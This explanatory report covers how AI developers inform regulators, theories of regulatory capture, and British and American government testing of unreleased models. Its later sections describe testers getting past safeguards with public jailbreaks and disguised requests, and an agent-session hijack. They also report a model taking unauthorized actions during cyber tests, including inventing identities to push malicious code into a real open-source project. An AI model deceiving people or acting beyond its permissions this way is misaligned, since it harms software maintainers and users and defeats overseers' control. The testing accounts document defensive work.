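# How AI developers inform governments and standards bodies, and the risk of regulatory capture

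## Why governments need developers' knowledge, and what regulatory capture is

AI developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose models, are among the main advisers to the governments that regulate them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors let officials test their models, answer public consultations, send staff to standards committees and publish safety policies that legislators later borrow from. Governments want this help because the company that built a new model has most of the knowledge about it. This arrangement creates a risk of what economists and political scientists call regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own interests.

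### What each side knows

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the information developers hold that regulators would want. It covers current and planned training runs, including the model's architecture, the computing power, the data and the objective that training rewards. It also covers safety test results, incidents that caused harm, near misses, and signs of dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, it covers safeguards, including cases where a company's own procedures failed or it never adopted them. Much of this information stays inside the company unless the company volunteers it or the law requires disclosure. Two of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind and a third did the research there, so the list of what companies should tell governments came partly from a company.

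Regulators have lacked knowledge that AI developers have. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, as Kolt and colleagues point out, did not address foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* (Mulani and Whittlestone, 2023) described a "foresight gap" in which the British government could not see advances coming. Public information was also getting scarcer, since OpenAI had declined to disclose the design of GPT-4 or the computing power behind it.

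Three labs had just promised Britain early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone thought that access would not be enough. A government may lack the staff to repeat a company's tests. Some facts about a model can't be learned by using it, and access to a finished model comes too late to give warning of its development. They proposed that labs also file written reports, ideally a month before training starts and again a month before release. They recognized that a lab that reports whatever its tests reveal has a reason to test less, so they suggested that officials give labs assurances about how they would use the reports.

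Officials know things that developers do not. Intelligence agencies hold classified information about who is trying to build a weapon and where those people get stuck, which a company testing its model for dangerous chemistry has to guess. Governments can also compel disclosure, impose fines and grant legal protection. They answer to voters, and an engineer's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's on questions such as how much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research.

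Knowledge passes from companies to officials through at least eight channels, and in each of them the company gets something back.

| Channel | What officials get | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Hands-on tests, sometimes before release | Early warning of faults; the credit of outside testing |
| Joint research | Test methods and tools | Government expertise, some of it secret |
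| Written comments | Technical detail and objections to a draft | A chance to change the wording |
| Drafting groups | Text that engineers can apply | A direct say in that text |
| Standards committees | Specialists' time and working practice | A standard close to what the firm already does |
| Testimony and lobbying | Explanations, forecasts, positions on bills | Personal access to legislators |
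| Staff moves | People who know how labs work | People who know how agencies work |
| Voluntary pledges | Commitments without the delay of legislation | Influence on where a later law starts |

### How a company practice becomes law

A standard is an agreed document that sets out how to make, measure or manage something. It may define terms, describe a test method or specify how an organisation should run its reviews. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

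Several kinds of organizations write standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US government, publishes voluntary guidance on AI for firms. The formal standards bodies work through committees and consensus. ISO and IEC work internationally and run a joint subcommittee on AI, while CEN, CENELEC and ETSI work in Europe, often at the European Commission's request. The IEEE, an association of engineers, also issues AI standards. Companies form consortia too, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which publishes shared safety practices.

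In an essay on AI safety standards written before the AI Act became law, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung described how safety standards usually develop in the United States. Safety specialists at different firms converge on a practice. A standards body then writes it up as a precise standard, under rules meant to give each interest a voice and a right of appeal. A legislature or agency that needs a technical requirement cites the standard instead of writing its own, and international bodies try to align the national versions.

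Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails, is a developer practice that partly became a government requirement. Developers were already doing it when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the makers of the largest models to report their red-team results, using guidance that NIST was to write. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before red-teaming had become a firmer requirement.

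Europe tends to do the reverse. Legislators pass a law in general terms, and standards bodies fill in the detail afterwards. Firms have an added incentive to follow officially cited European standards, because a firm that does so is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Either way, people who work for the regulated firms write much of the text. O'Keefe and colleagues listed the drawbacks of relying on private bodies, including the large share of industry representatives, weak democratic accountability and the price of the standards, which can cost hundreds of dollars a copy. They still expected standards to supply much of the content of AI regulation, because that is how legislators usually handle technical safety.

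### What capture means

The economic theory of capture begins with Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He was disputing the view that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry might want four things from the state's power to coerce, which no firm has: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) and fixed prices. An industry usually prefers control over entry to cash, because new entrants would take a share of any subsidy.

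Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not licensed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were tighter where railways ran short hauls and so competed directly with trucks, where farmers owned fewer trucks, and where roads were worse. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

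The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Even ProMarket, the magazine of the Chicago research centre named after Stigler, ran a retrospective that put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the work that followed and set out a model in which capture depends mainly on private information. The model has a legislature, an agency that supervises on its behalf, and a firm that knows something about itself that the other two do not. For example, a utility that hides how low its costs are can go on charging high prices. The agency sometimes finds out, which gives the firm a reason to reward it for silence, up to the value of the secret. The legislature can respond by paying the agency more for honest reports or by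 reducing what the firm gains from hiding information. A developer that alone knows a safeguard has failed is in the same position as the utility.

Silence is one way to exploit a regulator's ignorance. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described the reverse in a 2010 article in the *Duke Law Journal*, "Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture". An American agency has to consider the comments it receives on a proposed rule, however long and technical they are, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency overlooked something important. Nothing obliges the sender to be brief. A rich industry can therefore submit more than officials can digest, and more than smaller groups can afford to answer, until only the industry is still following the argument. Information capture in this sense needs no bribe and no false statement. (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies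 how public comments bring evidence to regulators.)

Carpenter and Moss (2014) give a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume of case studies. They define capture as regulation that turns consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture must therefore show what the public interest required, that the rule departed from it, and that the industry caused this deliberately. *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, says this standard is hard to meet.

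The barrier is deliberate, because every regulatory decision favours somebody. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the volume's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter warn against inferring that whoever benefits must have captured the regulator. Their example is the Federal Radio Commission, which refused in 1927 to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Historians had long attributed this to established stations keeping out competitors, but listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision, and the record contains no sign of improper pressure. In their view, correlations like those Stigler drew from truck weights are no longer enough to show capture.

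Another contributor, Nolan McCarty, showed that in a complex field even a regulator who cares only for the public will seem to lean towards industry, because the regulator needs the industry's information. The public may still do better under such a regulator than under a ban or no regulation at all. Seeming to lean towards industry is therefore not enough to show that a regulator has been captured, especially in AI.

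Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture from weak. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture inflicts, and η the smallest net benefit that makes regulating worthwhile. Before capture, the regulation is worthwhile if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong if B − K − C < η, and weak otherwise. Suppose a testing rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 60, and η is zero. If lobbying weakens the tests and causes a loss of 25, the rule still has a net benefit of 15, so the capture is weak and the public should keep the rule and try to repair it. If the loss is 50, the public is 10 worse off than with no rule, and it makes sense to abolish the rule or start again. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

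In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) starts from Stigler but reaches a different conclusion, that AI is better left to general law on contracts, negligence and fraud. Dickinson reasons that large technology firms gain a great deal from a rule skewed in their favor while each member of the public loses little, so the firms will probably shape whatever rules legislators write for them. This argument requires capture to be strong in most cases, which Moss and Carpenter doubt. Some of the firms would also willingly lobby for the policy Dickinson recommends.

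### Weaker rules and heavier burdens

Industry influence can weaken or prevent rules, which Moss and Carpenter call corrosive capture, or it can produce rules that burden rivals, which was Stigler's main interest. Moss and Carpenter think the corrosive form is now considerably more common in the United States.

The second form can work through sensible safety rules. Suppose a law requires every developer to run a testing programme that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 billion, but 10% for a firm with $50 million. The large firm gains from this difference whether or not it asked for the law. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two real examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the American requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective, which established companies manage far better than small innovators,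 and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, whose costs drove many smaller banks out.

Legislators can exempt small firms by setting a threshold, such as an amount of computing power used in training. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that such exemptions shrink over time, because a threshold set at today's frontier covers more and smaller firms each year as the frontier advances.

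Metcalf's 2025 article "AI safety and regulatory capture", in the journal *AI & Society*, treats safety rules as especially open to abuse by incumbents. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf argues that powerful firms can exploit such rules for economic or political advantage and describes the injustices that would result. The arithmetic shows that this is plausible, but the best available evidence mostly suggests that AI companies are not trying to do it.

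### What people close to AI policy have seen

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February of that year with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

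| Mechanism | What it consists of | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding, jobs and computing power for researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing the flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to industry expertise and famous executives | 7 |
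| Media capture | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |

Five other mechanisms, including the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, each came up in three to six interviews. Only one interviewee raised Wagner's concern about officials being overwhelmed with information, referring to the many industry comments on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. By contrast, companies withholding information came up in nine interviews. At least in early 2024, officials working on AI had too little information more often than too much.

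A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they own the data, and compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics. The staffer also recalled a hearing at which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government cybercrime officials to testify. Their testimony was expert and useful, but it included points that suited the exchange. Anyone taking advice from an AI developer likewise has to separate the useful expertise from the points that serve the developer's interests.

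Most interviewees feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed developers using regulation against competitors, and two of those played down the risk. One said that developers had yet to make money from their products, which is no longer true. The other said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars; the $5 million programme above would add half a percent to that cost. The second reason still applies to the largest developers, but not to a start-up that trains smaller models.

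Most of them also did not believe that American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had been. The sample was small and not random, and the figures record what informed people perceived before any Western government was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Newer evidence is more extensive but no closer to settling the matter. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, sorted 100 news articles published around the final AI Act negotiations and three AI summits, and found 249 instances matching one of 27 patterns of capture. That count measures how often journalists reported such behaviour, and a reported attempt at influence may have had no effect.

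### Safety research as an argument against rules

Agenda-setting topped the list in those interviews, and safety research may be developers' most effective way of doing it. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways a technology can reduce the burden of law on a company. Some techniques help a company avoid an existing rule, as when it trains on synthetic data in the hope that privacy law will not apply. Others help it shape future rules. Yew and Judge put open-source releases, alignment techniques and evaluations (developers' tests of what a model can do) in this second group.

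They describe a loop in the use of evaluations. Developers present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments of the form "if the model can do this, we will add that safeguard", but also say the science of testing is at an early stage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote during the 2024 debate over a California safety bill that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments and universities then fund research to develop the science, their involvement gives the tests more authority, and the voluntary commitments come to look sufficient.

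Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. They describe an effect, whereas Carpenter and Moss require intent for capture. The claim that the science of testing is immature was also true in 2024, and may still be. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared laws and policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of the research, and reported that for many risks no evaluation existed. The implications for regulation remain in dispute. An immature science is a poor basis for a rule that prescribes particular tests, but regulators could still make companies disclose which tests they ran and what they found.

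The two papers together also give a small example of officials taking a developer's description at face value. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Yew and Judge report that the European Parliament's archive unit described the method in its documents as a way to "ensure" that the AI follows those principles. Reuel and colleagues found that such methods are far from perfect and that users can get around them.

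Excluding companies would also cause problems. Reuel and colleagues list requirements that regulators wrote without the means to enforce them. For instance, the EU and the United States both told developers to report very large training runs, though nobody had a way to verify from outside whether such a run was taking place. Ball adds that several thresholds based on training compute missed the first "reasoning" models, which were clearly at the frontier but owed their ability to a different kind of training. Reuel and colleagues also note that badly designed duties can favour large companies over small ones. A regulator who refuses all industry advice may therefore create, through ignorance, the same barrier to entry that Stigler blamed on industry influence. Reuel and colleagues recommend having technical staff inside government who can use a company's information without having to trust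 the company.

Companies that help regulators and companies that capture them both start by telling officials something they did not know, so the advice itself seldom shows which is happening. The process around the advice is more informative, and four questions help to assess it. Who supplied the information, and did anyone without a stake in the result supply any? Who had enough access and skill to find errors or omissions in it? Who made the decision, and could they have decided against the company's advice? What did the parties publish so that outsiders could check the answers to the other three questions?

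## Government tests of unreleased models in the United States and Britain

Pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it, lets officials check some of the developer's claims themselves. Britain and the United States each have a government team that does this. The British team is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American team is part of NIST. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and is now called CAISSI. Both teams have found faults that developers then fixed, but they rely on developers to give them the models and cannot stop a release.

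### The agreements

AISI grew out of a meeting between the British government and companies whose models the institute would later test. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in Downing Street. Sunak recalled that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety.

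Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised Britain early access to their latest models. *Safety first?*, a May 2024 critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, cited reports that three of the four had not provided the access AISI requested.

OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the memoranda are not legally binding.

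Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the American centre on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so the centre now had agreements with all five labs that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted as major. In 2024 NIST had presented the agreements as safety research, but its *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* emphasised national security, voluntary product improvements and international competition. It also described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. That role could conflict with testing, because the centre would need to stay on good terms with companies that good testing sometimes upsets.

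By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or give the results in its announcement, so the figure shows how active the centre was but not how good its tests were. The agreements also allow classified testing, which lets officials use their secret knowledge about weapons but prevents outsiders from checking the results. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with AI and national security.

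### What the testers receive

What testers can discover depends on how much of the system they can see. The defence think tank RUSI, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommends that everyone use the same three terms for levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. White-box access lets them examine the model's internals, including its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Grey-box access falls somewhere between the two.

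In 2024 government testers typically prompted a model through its programming interface and could not inspect its training data, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that year, inferred from Anthropic's documentation that AISI had only the most limited access when it tested the first version of that model. The post warned that if testers cannot get past a model's refusals in the time they have, they may miss a dangerous ability that users discover months later. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

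Developers can solve this problem by supplying a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training or filters that make a model refuse requests. By 2026, according to NIST, developers frequently gave the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. To test the safeguards themselves, testers need access to the protective system and some knowledge of how it works.

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described the access they had given government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse using unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections on request so testers could examine the others separately. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards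 through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, records of known weaknesses, and live scores from the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content. The scores show testers how close an attack came to succeeding, which an ordinary user can't tell from a refusal.

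### How a test runs

The most detailed public account of the procedure is the technical report on the joint US and British test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a small set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that made the model appear weaker than it was. They then corrected the instructions and the software environment, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote them up.

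Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The test software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its actions so far. The model reasoned in writing and proposed a command. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This continued until the model finished the task or reached the step limit.

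The tests covered biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. AI development matters partly because a model that can improve other models might advance AI faster than its overseers can follow. American tests also cover chemical weapons. A separate project with the US Energy Department produced a filter for questions about nuclear weapons.

The two institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published them on 19 November. They warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release, a decision that remained with Anthropic. The institutes had limited time with the model, and they expected users to find better ways of using it, and more ways around its safeguards, than they had. They had also spent much less on running the model than it would cost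 to pay a person for the same tasks, another reason to think the scores understated its abilities.

### The joint tests of 2024

A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The table combines the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The "best other model" is the highest-scoring of the older models that the institutes tested for comparison.

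| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other model | o1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the American cyber challenges, Sonnet solved 13 out of 40 and the best other model solved 14. The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 40 pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate of 32.5%, the standard error is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7 percentage points. A gap of one challenge is only 2.5 points. The o1 result was more informative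 because o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

The same models also scored differently in the two rounds. The December comparison group consisted of the four models that the institutes had tested in November, including the upgraded Sonnet. The group's best score rose from 36% to 46% on the British apprentice tasks and fell from 57% to 49% on the American machine-learning tasks. These changes probably came from the way the institutes ran the tests, or from chance, and they are as large as most of the gaps between models.

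The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their software to compensate, and said that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in May of a "bait-and-switch" in which officials test one version and the public gets another. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this deliberately. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so early testers tend to get an unfinished version.

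In biology, Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions. When the American testers gave it specialist software, it outperformed the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Britain did not publish its biology results for either model. The American team got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The British team also got past the safeguards routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway, which it could do without government approval. Releasing it may well have been reasonable given its modest abilities.

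These two reports let outsiders see the tasks, comparisons and uncertainty. The American centre has since stopped publishing reports, so Britain is now the main source of published government results on new American models.

### Weaknesses found and fixed in 2025

By 2025 the two teams were spending more of their time helping developers repair their safeguards. In July CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unreported security flaws. It first thought that attackers could not use them, but then found that a skilled attacker could combine them with a weakness in the AI model to take over the agent's session and act as the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

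CAISI's team learned how ChatGPT Agent worked through early access, but it attacked the released version. The episode is therefore better evidence that early access helps later testing than that governments catch faults before launch.

AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, before release, and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded to different reports by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, or retraining its classifiers. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to get past the whole system, and developing them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

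Both governments tested the classifiers protecting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several ways to disguise a harmful request so that the classifiers missed it. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and used other findings to improve its detection systems. One finding exposed a more general weakness, so the company redesigned the architecture of its safeguards. Like OpenAI, Anthropic concluded that the same testers find more through continuing work than in a single test before a launch.

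The companies under test wrote these accounts, which make up most of the public record of what government testers found. They chose what to include and could easily have left out faults they declined to fix. The governments confirmed the accounts only in outline. AISI said the work was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers improve their security, then referred readers to the companies' posts, and NIST did the same. Still, the accounts are specific and describe embarrassing failures, and both governments endorsed them.

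### AISI's tests of 2026 models

AISI's own published findings on the most capable models of 2026 have been much more alarming than the 2024 scores. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, and could compare it with earlier systems because it had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

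Such challenges test one skill at a time. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI tested a newer version of the model a month later and that it did even better.

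| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | Never completed |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |

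The first two ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected organization. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional research company with realistic protections. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Building and securing it took five months, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for a while, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). OpenAI's models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

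GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) also gives reasons for caution: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI added that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. But AISI regarded the result as a minimum, since better software around the model, more money or human help could improve it.

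These tests gave ministers evidence about models from people who did not work for the developers, and officials acted on it. After the April test, ministers cited AISI's judgement of Mythos in an open letter to British businesses, as Wiggin's *Cyber security government publishes open letter to businesses* describes. In December the NCSC told organizations to review their risk assessments and warned that those from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. AISI shared the Zero Energy results with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before his speech on keeping AI under human control.

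Testing at this level has its own dangers. Over the summer, AISI ran cyber tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge, who refused. Investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic blamed failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, and paused some external cyber evaluations. The pause was sensible, but it also showed that a developer can suspend outside testing whenever it sees a need.

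### Access without legal power

AISI has more skill and money than most similar bodies. When its first chair arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI said it had more than 30 technical researchers. It recruits from the private sector despite paying less. In September 2026, Bloomberg described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world (published in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The next month, the government announced another £120 million for it (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Its testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, and several other governments' institutes have adopted it.

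Britain's AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only new legislation could change that.

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time the institute had missed testing one of the company's models before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had received it. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official explained to Politico that "they're American companies", as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses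 ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarizes press reports that access resumed after 17 days, following private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain had no legal right to access that it could invoke with either the companies or the American government.

Testing a model after release is still useful, but users already have it by then and the developer has less reason to change it. Testers' dependence on developers for access could also affect what they are willing to say. In Dal Bó's model of capture, a firm rewards an agency for keeping quiet about what it finds, and early access to the next AI model could be such a reward. Anthropic left AISI out weeks after the institute reported on Mythos 5's unauthorized actions, but there is no evidence that the two were connected, and the restriction applied to everyone abroad. AISI has also kept publishing unwelcome results about both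 companies. It may have good security reasons for keeping other results private, such as its biology findings from 2024, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding them for those reasons or as a favour to a developer.

The American centre is in a similar position, since its access is voluntary and, as of May 2026, it had no permanent basis in law. The US government can still use export controls to block a model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that on 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary used them to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly because of a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July.

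The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued since 2024 that testing means little unless someone can act on the results. It compares AI with medicines, where companies help design the trials but a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. In July 2026 it called for a dedicated British regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

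Defenders of the voluntary system can point to the repairs made in 2025. Outside researchers with an ordinary account could not have read the monitoring models' reasoning or switched off one protection to examine another, and OpenAI would probably have banned them partway through. If they had found a serious flaw and published it, attackers would have learned of it at the same time as the company. OpenAI also did custom engineering for AISI, which a reluctant company might do slowly or badly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body.

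These are strong arguments for deep access and for giving developers time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but a law could require both, so they are weaker arguments for leaving access to the developer's discretion. A separate regulator, like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute now proposes, could hold the legal powers while AISI kept its technical role. However, AISI would presumably have to tell the regulator what it found. Engineers who now show AISI an unfinished safeguard every week might show it much less if a bad result could delay their launch.

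## The dispute over who controls the American testing centre

The American testing centre depends on the White House as well as on the developers whose models it examines. In 2026 White House officials asked a new director to resign within days, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, and began to take over its management. During the same months OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, argued for giving the centre more money and responsibility.

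### New names and short-lived directors

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department's announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security and promised to free innovators from them, although the institute had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone.

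The centre's mission did change, however. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden back doors in models from adversary countries. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That last duty conflicts with testing, because officials who argue that foreign governments should leave American models alone have a reason to hope their own tests find little wrong with them.

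In autumn 2026, CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions.

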